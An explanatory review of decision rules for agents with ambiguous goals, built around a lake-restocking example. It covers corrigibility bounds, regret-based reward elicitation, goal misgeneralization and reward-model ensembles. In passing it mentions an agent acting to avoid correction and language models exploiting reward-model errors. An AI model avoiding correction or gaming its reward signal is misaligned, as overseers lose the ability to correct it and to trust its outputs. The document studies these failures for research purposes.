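Irrelevant facts have a similar effect. Suppose an agent's choice matters only in wet years under A and only in dry years under C, and it makes one plan for each kind of year. It then splits its plan for dry years in two, one for when a distant star looks redder and one for when it looks bluer. If the two cases are equally likely and the agent counts every combination of choices equally, the variance under C halves, because the two choices partly average out. Equalising the variances then enlarges C's unit by about 41 per cent. Armstrong therefore sees more merit in equal ranges than their simplicity suggests.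 One commenter on his post objects that ranges make behaviour depend on very remote possibilities. Another points out that estimating a variance from a sample of options is easier than finding the best and the worst.

The first objector would rather give some ordinary resource, such as a dollar, the same value under every theory. For the lake, the resource might be a day of the agent's work on other tasks. Suppose a day is worth 1 under A, 0.4 under B and 0.01 under C. Measured in days, restocking gains 10 under A or B and loses 500 under C, so a minimax-regret agent does about 2 per cent of the restocking. This scale gives the most influence to the translation that assigns the lowest value to the resource.

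### One scale for each decision, or one for all

Equalising ranges or variances lets an agent compare translations that have no common scale, but there is a limit to how well any method can do this. D'Aspremont and Gevers restate a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow: if a planner can make no comparisons between people and has at least three options, only a dictatorship satisfies menu independence and ranks every dominated option below the one that dominates it. For an ambiguous goal, a dictatorship means that the agent picks one translation and ignores the others. Proportional regret avoids this by violating menu independence, as in the poison example.

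An agent that equalises the translations anew for each decision can choose one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with an example of three options and three theories.

| Weight on the theory | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

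When only two options are available, any such method makes the difference between them the same size under every theory, so the agent chooses the option favored by the theories with more total weight. It chooses Q over P with a total weight of 0.7 in favor, R over Q with 0.7, and P over R with 0.6.

They recommend scaling the translations so that each has the same average range or variance over all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely the agent initially thought each decision was. The scale then stays the same across decisions, and a decision can matter more under one translation than under another. Suppose the average range is 20 under A, 8 under B and 50 under C. Restocking gains half of an average range if A or B is right, and loses a tenth of one if C is right. Under minimax regret, the agent now restocks 5/6 of the lake, because the loss under C is small compared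 with C's average range.

To find these averages, the agent has to consider every decision it might face and assign each one a probability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that people often can't do this, because they want to establish which choice is correct and leave open how to find it. An agent's designers need a method it can carry out, so they would have to estimate the averages from a sample of decisions, and the sample they picked would affect how much of the lake the agent restocked.

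## Whether evidence and questions recover the lost value

Two translations may be so opposed that anything good under one is bad under the other, however the agent scales them. Suppose the possible goals include a reward function R and a reversed copy, −mR + b with m above 0, and the agent's choices make some difference under R. Turner proves that every policy then has a proportional regret (the share of the attainable value that it loses) of at least 1/2 under at least one of the two. No decision rule can avoid this loss unless the agent learns more about its goal.

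Proportional regret does not depend on a goal's zero or unit, so m and b make no difference. A policy that loses a share p under R therefore loses 1 − p under the reversed goal, and at least one of these losses is 1/2 or more. In the two rooms, alternating loses half under either goal, and no other division has a smaller worst loss.

The lake agent faces the same limit, because C's values are A's reversed and halved. Shore planting removes the limit, because C's values for the two projects together are no longer a reversed copy of A's. By doing all the planting and about 80 per cent of the restocking, the agent loses at most 36 per cent of the attainable value under any translation. But Turner also shows that designers who know little about the goal cannot expect to avoid the limit. If the possible goals include every way of giving each state a reward between two fixed numbers, they include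 the reverse of each goal.

The theorem covers policies that cannot depend on which goal is right. An agent that learns something about its goal before it acts may do better.

### When correction comes too late

Turner considers a supervisor who can replace the agent's policy after t steps with the best one for the true goal. He calls this perfect corrigibility and admits that it is optimistic, because a real supervisor would rarely know the best policy and the agent might act to avoid correction. Even then, the correction may come too late to recover any of the value. In one of his examples, the agent must make an irreversible first move, and the best direction depends on which goal is the true one.

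The rooms become such a case if the agent starts outside them and each door locks behind it. An agent that enters room a when room b is right loses everything, however soon someone tells it about the mistake. Tossing a coin would reduce its expected loss only to half.

Correction works better when the agent can undo what it has done. Suppose that after t steps the agent can always return to its starting point within k more. Turner proves that its proportional regret is then at most

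1 − γ^(t + k),

where the discount factor γ is the importance of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99 and t + k is 10, the agent loses at most about 10 per cent of the attainable value. With 100 steps the bound is 63 per cent, so a slow correction guarantees little. If γ is 1 and the agent can get from any state to any other, it loses nothing, because early mistakes don't affect a long-run average.

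The prospect of an answer changes what the lake agent should do now. Suppose that restocking is irreversible, that the designers will say next year which translation is right, and that waiting until then loses a tenth of the project's benefit. Restocking now instead of next year gains 1 under A and 0.4 under B, and loses 5 under C. By the share formula, a minimax-regret agent restocks 1/6 of the lake now, with a largest regret of 0.83. Without the promised answer, it would restock 2/3, with a largest regret of 3.33. An expected-value agent with equal weights, which would otherwise restock the whole lake, now waits. So does an alpha-maxmin agent with an alpha above 1/6. Most of the disagreement between the rules disappears when a reliable answer is coming and waiting for it loses little.

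Turner abandons worst-case regret because it is too demanding when an agent is forced to make irreversible choices. He instead considers an agent that maximises its average performance over the plausible goals until a human tells it the right one.

### A question for the goal's authors

Observing the lake more would not help, because the translations all predict the same data. Econometricians call this an identification problem, a term that Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1949. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* explains that more data of the same kind cannot solve such a problem. Researchers need either stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. The designers' answers are a different kind of data because they depend on what the designers meant by the goal.

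Suppose the agent can ask "is C right?", and the designers answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, whichever translation is right. The agent plans to restock a share n of the lake if they say no and a share y if they say yes. Its expected regret is

10(1 − 0.9n − 0.1y) under A, and 5(0.1n + 0.9y) under C.

Under minimax regret, the best plan is to restock everything after a "no" and 1/11 after a "yes". Both regrets are then 10/11, so the largest regret falls from 3.33 to 0.91. The agent still restocks a little after a "yes" because the designers might be wrong, and a missed project under A loses twice as much value as a mistaken one under C.

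| Rule | Without the question | After "no" | After "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxmin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 1 | 1/11 |
| Alpha-maxmin: restocks everything if alpha is below | 0.667 | 0.947 | 0.18 |
| Smooth ambiguity, equal initial weights | 0.079/a | 0.265/a | 0 |
| Expected value, equal initial weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rules use the answer to update the weights. After a "no", Bayes' rule changes the weights on A, B and C from a third each to 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19, so the smooth-ambiguity agent restocks over three times as much as before (up to the whole lake). For the other rules, the table gives the plan the agent would make before asking.

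Asking the question also makes the choice of initial weights less important. Two expected-value agents with weights of 0.55 and 0.60 on C disagreed about the lake however long they watched it. Once they ask, both restock after a "no" and leave the lake alone after a "yes". So would any agent that starts with a weight on C between about 0.13 and 0.93 and splits the rest evenly.

Only the maxmin agent gains nothing from the answer. A plan to restock after a "no" is worth −0.5 under C, because the designers say no by mistake a tenth of the time. If they were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the plan would be worth −0.005, still less than doing nothing. If they were never wrong, a "no" would rule C out and the agent would restock the whole lake. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't help a maxmin agent unless it removes all error. Its designers must either answer without error or let it treat a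 sufficiently reliable answer as certain.

For minimax regret, accuracy helps steadily. If the designers are right with probability p, at least 1/2, the largest regret is

10(1 − p) / (2 − p).

The largest regret is 3.33 when the answer is no better than a coin toss and 0 when it is always right. The agent could reduce it to about 0.25 by asking three times, if the errors were independent. But a designer who has misunderstood the question, or has never thought about native plants, will probably make the same mistake each time.

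### What an answer is worth

Charles Manski gives formulas in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* for the value of information that rules out some states of the world. For a project with a neutral alternative, let G and L be the largest gain and loss before the answer, and G′ and L′ the largest gain and loss under the translations that remain. The value of the answer under minimax regret is the fall in the largest regret,

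GL/(G + L) − G′L′/(G′ + L′),

where the second term is 0 if the remaining translations agree about whether to act. Under maxmin, the value is the rise in the guaranteed result. Neither can be negative. The lake agent can use the formulas to decide which question to ask, as long as the designers' answers are free of error.

| Question | Answer | Translations left | Rise in guaranteed value | Fall in largest regret |
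| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is A right? | Yes | A | 10 | 3.33 |
| Is A right? | No | B, C | 0 | 1.11 |
| Is B right? | Yes | B | 4 | 3.33 |
| Is B right? | No | A, C | 0 | 0 |
| Is C right? | Yes | C | 0 | 3.33 |
| Is C right? | No | A, B | 4 | 3.33 |

Under minimax regret, the agent should ask about C, since either answer removes all its regret. It doesn't need to find out whether A or B is right, because both favour restocking. Under maxmin, any question might turn out to be worthless, so the agent has no reason to give up anything in advance to ask one.

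The formulas don't apply directly to answers that are right only 90 per cent of the time, because such answers rule nothing out. The agent can still compare its plans with and without the question. A minimax-regret agent would accept a loss of up to 2.42 (3.33 minus 0.91) to ask about C. An expected-value agent with equal weights would accept a loss of up to about 1.03, and a maxmin agent would accept none.

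Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2018) gives an example in which checking first loses almost as much value as it adds. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes to a banquet falls down some stairs. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will tolerate, or ten are, which the client won't. Carrying on is worth 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second, and going back for new cupcakes is worth 0. The robot can also open the box and count before it decides, which lowers the value of the outcome by 4,999. Counting has a regret of 4,999 in either case, while carrying on and going back could each have a regret of 10,000. A minimax-regret robot therefore counts. It would do so even if it could toss a coin to choose between carrying on and going back, since that has an expected regret of 5,000. A maxmin robot goes back. An expected-value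 robot counts if it thinks the two cases equally likely, but not if it gives either of them a probability of 51 per cent.

### Plans that the agent abandons

The value of a question also depends on whether the agent keeps to its plan once it has the answer. Bocconi University's *when future feels fuzzy* describes two rules for good decisions over time. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out its planned best response to some news when that news arrives. Consequentialism requires it to ignore outcomes that the news has ruled out. An agent that maximizes expected value satisfies both rules if it updates its weights by Bayes' rule, but under ambiguity the two rules can conflict.

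Suppose the agent in the two rooms can ask the designers which room is right, and their answer is correct 90 per cent of the time. Going wherever they say is worth 0.9 whichever room is right, so both maxmin and minimax regret favour this plan. It loses only a tenth of the attainable value, well below Turner's limit of a half. But suppose the designers say "a" and the agent then applies either rule again. It still can't rule out b, so it faces the same problem as before it asked and divides its time evenly, which is worth 0.5. It would do the same after "b", so the answer doesn't affect what it does.

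The minimax-regret agent also goes back to restocking 2/3 of the lake after either answer, and its largest regret returns to 3.33. The smooth-ambiguity agent revises its plan less. If it plans before asking, by averaging over the possible answers under each translation and then applying phi, it intends to restock 0.52/a of the lake after a "no". Once it hears the "no" and updates its weights, it restocks only 0.265/a.

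This failure to learn comes from updating each hypothesis separately. Halpern and Leung imagine a passer-by who tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This report is more likely if one cupcake is broken than if ten are, but someone who was already sure of either number would stay sure, so the robot's set still contains both opinions. It would contain both even if the passer-by said that the first 990 were intact.

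### Weighting or discarding hypotheses

Halpern and Leung propose giving each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1. After each piece of evidence, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1. It multiplies each regret by the weight of the corresponding hypothesis and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. With equal initial weights, the passer-by's report leaves the one-cupcake hypothesis at 1 and reduces the other to about 0.39. The weighted regret of carrying on is then about 3,900, less than the 4,999 for counting, so the robot carries on.

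In the rooms, the answer "a" leaves a with a weight of 1 and b with 1/9, so the agent spends 90 per cent of its time in a. Following this rule after either answer is worth 0.82 on average, much better than 0.5, but the agent still departs from its original plan, which was worth 0.9. At the lake, it restocks 18/19 after a "no" and 2/11 after a "yes", with a largest expected regret of 1.29. These weights start equal and change only with evidence, so the designers don't have to judge in advance which translation is more plausible. Halpern and Leung warn that the method suits only evidence from a stable source. It would go wrong if, for example, the designers changed their minds about the goal between answers.

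The agent could instead discard any hypothesis whose likelihood relative to the best one falls below a threshold, an approach Halpern and Leung credit to Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent discards b after the answer "a" and carries out its plan in full. With a threshold of 0.1, it keeps b and alternates between the rooms. Discarding would also let a maxmin agent act on the 90 per cent answer about the lake. Halpern and Leung object that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

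### Choosing the set so that plans hold

Epstein and Schneider also identified a condition, called rectangularity, under which maxmin plans stay consistent. Roughly, the agent's set of probability distributions must contain every combination of the beliefs it might hold after each piece of news. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a worst-case planner can work backwards one step at a time for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if its uncertainty is rectangular.

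Rectangularity would make the agent in the rooms consistent, but only by making it give up the better plan. The agent's set would have to include the combination in which b is right when the designers say "a" and a is right when they say "b". In that case the designers' answer would always be wrong, and following it would be worth 0. The agent would therefore plan to alternate from the start, and would get 0.5 instead of 0.9.

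Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when an agent can safely decide again after seeing the data. In his example, a policy's effect in a study was either −2 or +2, with equal probability. Its effect on the decision maker's own population may differ from that by up to 1, but she believes this effect averages zero. Always approving the policy therefore has an expected value of 0, the same as always rejecting it, and she breaks the tie in favour of approval. If she will learn the study's result exactly and considers each result separately, the worst effect is −3 after a result of −2 and +1 after a result of +2. These average −1, so she rejects the policy. But that pair of worst cases contradicts her belief that the average is zero, so deciding separately after each result has led her to act on beliefs that were not in her original set.

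Lim proves that this cannot happen if the set has a structure he calls partially identified ambiguity. The agent must have a fixed probability for each thing the data can reveal and, separately for each of those things, leave open only what the data can't reveal. When all the distributions in the set predict the data equally well, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

The lake agent would meet the condition if it fixed C's weight at 1/3 and left open how the rest is split between A and B, because answers about C give no information about that split. A maxmin agent with this set of weights restocks after a "no" and does nothing after a "yes", whether it decides before or after it hears the answer. But the designers have to choose C's weight, which is what they hoped to avoid. In the two rooms, fixing one weight fixes the other too, so no ambiguity is left and the agent maximises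 expected value.

*The Price of Relearning* (2026) compares an agent that commits to its plan, one that plans backwards with a rectangular set, and one that decides afresh at each stage. The three agree for every reward only if two conditions hold, neither of which implies the other. The first is rectangularity. The second is that any new view the agent later forms of its ambiguity gives the same worst-case values as the view it carried forward. An agent that reread its old goal after every answer and rebuilt its translation set from scratch could easily violate the second condition.

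### Consistent smooth choice

Rectangularity helps less with smooth ambiguity. In *Dynamic consistency and rectangularity for the smooth ambiguity model*, Savochkin (2025) finds a similar condition for that rule, but concludes that it allows consistent choice in fewer cases than one would hope. Borgonovo and colleagues use the form of the rule in which an imaginary adversary is penalized for changing the weights. They show that, under mild conditions, the agent can first find the adversary's weights and then act as an ordinary Bayesian, starting with those weights and updating them as evidence arrives.

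For the lake agent with an a of 1, equal initial weights and the 90 per cent question, these distorted weights are about 1 per cent on A, 11 per cent on B and 89 per cent on C. After a "yes", the agent leaves the lake alone. After a "no", the updated weights give restocking an average value of zero, and because value is linear in x, the agent is indifferent between all shares. It therefore has no reason to abandon its plan to restock 52 per cent, but it has to remember the plan because the updated weights don't favour that share over any other.

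The distorted weights also depend on which questions the agent expects to ask. Without the question, they were 17, 27 and 56 per cent. An agent that asked an unplanned question would therefore have started with the wrong weights. If it recalculated them, it would again be deciding afresh.

### Committing to the plan

The simplest remedy is for the agent to fix its plan before asking a question and then follow that plan. In the rooms example, this commitment is worth 0.4, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5. In the lake example, it keeps the largest regret at 0.91 instead of 3.33. Lim also uses the plan made in advance as the benchmark, because that plan preserves the decision maker's original beliefs. People find such commitments hard to keep, but designers can build them into an agent.

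Commitment requires the agent to act in ways its rule would now reject. After hearing "a", it must spend all its time in a, although the answer could still be wrong and dividing its time would have a better worst case. This is justified because the plan does well on average over the answers the designers might have given, including the one they didn't give. A strict consequentialist would object that the other answer no longer matters, but a consequentialist who uses maxmin or minimax regret gets 0.5 in the rooms, whichever room is right.

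A similar choice arises when options disappear, such as a chance to drain the lake that lasts only one day. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) ask whether an agent should keep measuring regret against options it has already passed up. If it does, they can characterise when a form of dynamic consistency is guaranteed. But measuring regret this way doesn't make the agent in the rooms follow the answer, because none of its options has disappeared.

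Plans also cover only the answers that the agent foresaw. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that consistency should apply only to the contingencies that a decision maker has in mind and plans for, and that it then no longer conflicts with ambiguity. An agent that learns something unexpected therefore breaks no plan by reconsidering. If the designers answered "is C right?" by saying that they had meant the lake's birds, a plan for "yes" and "no" would not cover their reply, and the agent would have to add a new translation and start over.

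## Tests of the rules with uncertain rewards

The lake and the two rooms are hand-picked examples, so they cannot show how much the choice of rule matters across many problems. Experiments give some evidence of this, but each compares only some of the rules.

### Random costs and random projects

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, study planners who must invest in power stations and similar projects without agreed probabilities for the future. Their simplest test has two scenarios and three decisions. The cost of each decision in each scenario is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The planner uses either maxmin, which here means choosing the decision with the lowest worst-case cost, or minimax regret. The score is the chosen decision's average cost over the two scenarios.

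Maxmin picks the decision with the lowest of three worst costs, which averages 16/35. That decision's other cost averages half as much, so the average cost under maxmin is three quarters of 16/35, which is 12/35, or 0.3429. In a simulation, minimax regret did better, at 0.3286. Anderson and Zachary do not report the result for a planner who minimises the average cost, but it is 13/40, or 0.325. Maxmin is 0.018 above this minimum and minimax regret is 0.004 above it. An alpha-maxmin planner with an alpha of 1/2 would also get 0.325, because with two scenarios the average of the worst and best costs is the average of all the costs.

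Maxmin does worse partly because a scenario that is bad whatever the planner does can decide which option it picks. In one of Anderson and Zachary's cases, British homes may or may not switch to hydrogen heating. The hydrogen network would be expensive however many power stations the planner builds, but its cost could determine which scenario is the worst. Such fixed costs don't affect regret, because regret compares options within the same scenario.

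The score favours rules that stay close to the average because it treats the scenarios as equally likely. If the score were the worst outcome across the scenarios, maxmin would win by definition. The test also has no safe option, so we learn little from it about paralysis. We can add one by supposing that a project's value under each of two translations is an independent random number between −1 and 1, that inaction is worth 0, and that the agent can do any share of the project. The results then follow from the rules' definitions.

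| Rule | Problems in which the agent acts | Average share | Average value | Average of the largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxmin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Minimax regret | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.148 | 0.10 |
| Alpha-maxmin with an alpha of 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.17 |
| Expected value, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.17 |

When a safe option is available, a maxmin agent gives up a quarter of the average value that an expected-value agent gets, and a minimax-regret agent gives up about a ninth. A smooth-ambiguity agent with equal weights would again act whenever the expected-value agent does, with shares that depend on *a*.

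### Rewards known only within bounds

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent with an ambiguous goal. The agent acts step by step and knows how the world works, but it knows only an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each action in each state.

They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), which measure how often it takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value under a reward function r is then the sum of r(s, a) · f(s, a), written r · f, and its largest regret is

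MR(f) = max_r max_g (r · g − r · f),

where r is any reward function within the limits and g is any rival policy. A maxmin planner can work backwards one step at a time. The same method fails for regret, because it would let an imaginary adversary pick a new reward function at every step, when only one can be right.

Regan and Boutilier instead keep a short list of reward functions, each with its best policy. They find the policy whose largest regret over the list is smallest, then search all the permitted reward functions for the one under which this policy has the most regret. If that regret is larger than the policy's regret under every reward function on the list, they add the new reward function and repeat. Otherwise they stop, because the policy minimizes the largest regret over all the permitted reward functions.

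In the lake example, suppose the list starts with translation A alone. The agent plans to restock everything, and the search finds that this plan has a regret of 5 under C. With C on the list, the agent plans to restock 2/3. No translation gives this new plan a regret above 10/3, so the search ends without using B. This fits a more general result from Anderson and Zachary that at most n + 1 scenarios determine a minimax choice of n adjustable quantities. The lake agent adjusts one quantity, so two translations are enough.

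Searching for the worst reward function is slow, and exact answers are practical only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10 per cent.

The agent could also ask whether a reward is at least b, where b is halfway between that reward's current limits. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing the reward to ask about. The simpler one picks the reward whose limits are furthest apart. The other gives more weight to rewards that matter to the current policy, or to the rival policy against which its regret is largest. They tested each method with both maxmin and minimax regret in 20 random worlds, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards.

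Minimax regret with the weighted questions did best. It found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and brought the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100, which is fewer than two questions per reward. Its policies were also much closer than maxmin's to the best policy for the true rewards. After the first few questions, it had a higher guaranteed value than maxmin, which chooses policies to maximize that value, because its questions revealed more about the rewards that mattered.

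The agent reached zero regret without learning most of its goal. The ranges of possible rewards still had 68 per cent of their original total width, compared with 16 per cent when it always asked about the widest range. A larger problem, in which the agent divides computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the agent asked about only 12 per cent of the combinations. With maxmin, the weighted questions covered 68 per cent of the combinations and the policies were worse.

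This is the most direct evidence for minimax regret with ambiguous goals, because the uncertainty is about the reward itself. At the lake, the agent might ask whether full restocking is worth at least 2.5, halfway between −5 and 10. If the answer is yes, it restocks fully. If the answer is no, it restocks a third, and its largest regret falls from 3.33 to 1.67. But the experiments assume that the designers have a number in mind and always answer correctly.

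Separate limits on each reward also describe a goal less precisely than a list of translations does. If the lake agent had only the limits, it would know that restocking is worth between −5 and 10 and shore planting between −2 and 6. It would have to allow for both having their lowest values at once, which no translation implies. A maxmin agent would then reject the combination of restocking and planting that it accepts when it considers the translations.

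### Training against hostile mazes

Programmers who train an agent by trial and error also have to choose the situations it learns from. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of generating mazes, each matching a decision rule. Random mazes correspond to expected value with equal weights. For maxmin, a second program learns to build mazes in which the agent scores as little as possible. For minimax regret, the program learns to build mazes in which a second agent scores much more than the first, and the gap between their scores is used as an estimate of regret.

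The maxmin program learned to wall off the goal, which left the agent nothing to learn. The regret program gained nothing by doing this, because both agents fail in an impossible maze and the gap between them is zero. It began with easy mazes and made them harder as the agent improved. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents in mazes they had not seen. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained on regret reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for those trained on maxmin and none for those trained on random mazes. In another, called Maze, agents trained on regret succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others in none.

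An impossible maze is like a translation under which the agent's choice makes no difference. Suppose the lake agent had a fourth translation under which every option was worth −20. Every share of the restocking would then have the same worst value, so maxmin would rank them equally. An alpha-maxmin agent with an alpha below 1 would restock the whole lake, because only the best value would still vary. The shares chosen under minimax regret and smooth ambiguity would not change.

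*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of training to agents that learn the wrong goal. In one example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. It may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese anywhere else. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in most training mazes, much as fish, clear water and plants all fitted the lake's old record.

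Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a share d of the training mazes separates the two goals, and training stops within ε of the best possible average. If d is at most ε, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly, because failing in all the separating mazes lowers its average by at most d, which is within the allowed ε. If a share q of the mazes the agent later meets separates the goals, and pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than C in each of these, its average loss across all the later mazes can exceed qC.

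The second theorem guarantees that any agent whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best value for the true goal, whatever mix of mazes it meets later. The proof relies on the agent being able to see which maze it is in. A single policy can then be best in every maze, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. An agent with several translations cannot see which one is right. At the lake, its regret can be 10/3 even if it follows the rule exactly, so the same proof would guarantee only that it came within 10/3 + ε of the best value.

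Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods in three small grid worlds. In the corner maze, agents trained on randomly chosen mazes pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of those mazes had the cheese outside the corner. Methods that concentrate on high-regret mazes needed 1 per cent or less. The most advanced method, given the best achievable score for each maze, worked in all three worlds even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

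The method did worse when it had to estimate the best achievable score from the agent's own attempts. With these estimates, it fell behind random training in a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the mazes that distinguished between the goals, chests were rare and the agent seldom scored well by chance, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The lake agent would not have this problem, because it can calculate the best value under each translation.

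Maxmin failed altogether in a test that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe in an appendix, in which they trained agents on the mazes with the lowest scores. For most training mixtures, about 80 per cent of the mazes that the program kept in the corner world were impossible, compared with about 18 per cent of those generated at random with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. One cause is the rule itself, because if any maze is impossible, every policy has the same worst score and maxmin permits all of them. The agents also received too few rewards to learn from, but that training problem would not affect an agent that calculates its choice from known values.

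Both studies are indirect evidence about ambiguous goals, because they measure regret across environments and the true reward is available in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in the mazes where the goals call for different behavior, and leave uncertain goals to future work. The equivalent for the lake agent would be designers who say which translation is right whenever the translations disagree. The results suggest that regret is good at finding the cases where the designers' answer would matter, as it was in Regan and Boutilier's experiments. They do not show what the agent should do if nobody answers.

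### Reward models that disagree

Developers of language models often cannot supply the true reward even in training. They train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. Beyond some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model exploits the reward model's errors. One remedy is to use a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores with a cautious rule.

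Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models. The mean corresponds to expected value with equal weights, and the lowest score corresponds to maxmin. The mean minus λ times the variance approximates smooth ambiguity, with λ = a/2. The researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the preferences in the training data, because people often disagree.

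In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with a single reward model, all three rules improved the final answers, by up to about 30 per cent with clean data and 75 per cent with noisy data. Unlike the two cautious rules, however, the mean was eventually exploited when the data were noisy.

When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the scores, the cautious rules reduced exploitation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty, of 0.01, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Without an ensemble, this penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the answers were noticeably worse. With noisy data, disagreement between the reward models grew about 2.5 times during training under the mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. The language model had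 been finding answers that some reward models overrated, and the variance penalty discouraged this.

Coste and colleagues did not test minimax regret or alpha-maxmin, but a small example suggests how they would fare. Suppose three reward models each give a plain answer a score of 6. Two of them give a padded answer 1, and the third, which is faulty, gives it 20.

| Rule | Plain answer | Padded answer | Choice |
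| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value, equal weights | 6 | 7.3 | Padded |
| Maxmin | 6 | 1 | Plain |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 14 | 5 | Padded |
| Alpha-maxmin with an alpha of 1/2 | 6 | 10.5 | Padded |
| Smooth ambiguity, equal weights, a = 1 | 6 | 1.4 | Plain |

Minimax regret chooses the answer with the faulty score because it treats 20 as a value the agent could really miss. Alpha-maxmin also chooses it unless alpha is above about 0.74. If the three scores came from rival translations instead, and the third was right, the plain answer would forfeit 14 and minimax regret's choice would be better. The case for each rule therefore depends on whether a very high score is likely to be a mistake. Reward models are noisy estimates of one target, and a search through thousands of answers tends to find their overestimates. A translation can be extreme without being mistaken, although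 a poor one could also contain errors for an agent to exploit.

More recent work also uses the cautious rules. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest score in a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a formula that covers all three methods Coste and colleagues compared. The formula is the exponential certainty equivalent for smooth ambiguity, with a = 1/β.

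With a λ of 1/2, the variance penalty gives the padded answer an absurd score of about −33, for the reason given earlier. Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend this approximation for small ensembles, because these contain too few scores to estimate the finer details of the exact formula. They also cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that relying on the lowest score can do worse than using the mean when the ensemble is too small or its members are too similar.

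Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, which makes λ equal to 1/(2β). With the penalty of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, but they used 0.1 and 0.5. The suggestion is purely theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings need not match.

A different kind of caution is to keep the model close to its original behaviour. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that this kind of conservative training on a fixed dataset can make the model exploit reward errors more when it later learns from new answers.

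No way of combining scores helps with an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean error is

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

Five judges with independent errors reduce the variance to 20 per cent of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they reduce it only to 68 per cent, and no number of extra judges would bring it below 60 per cent. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If an answer were worse by some amount and every judge overrated it by that much more, the scores would be the same. Only an outside check can tell the two cases apart. Likewise, comparing the values for fish, water and plants would not reveal that the lake's designers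 had meant its birds.

None of these experiments tested all four rules on the same problem or started from a goal that an agent had translated from one world model to another.
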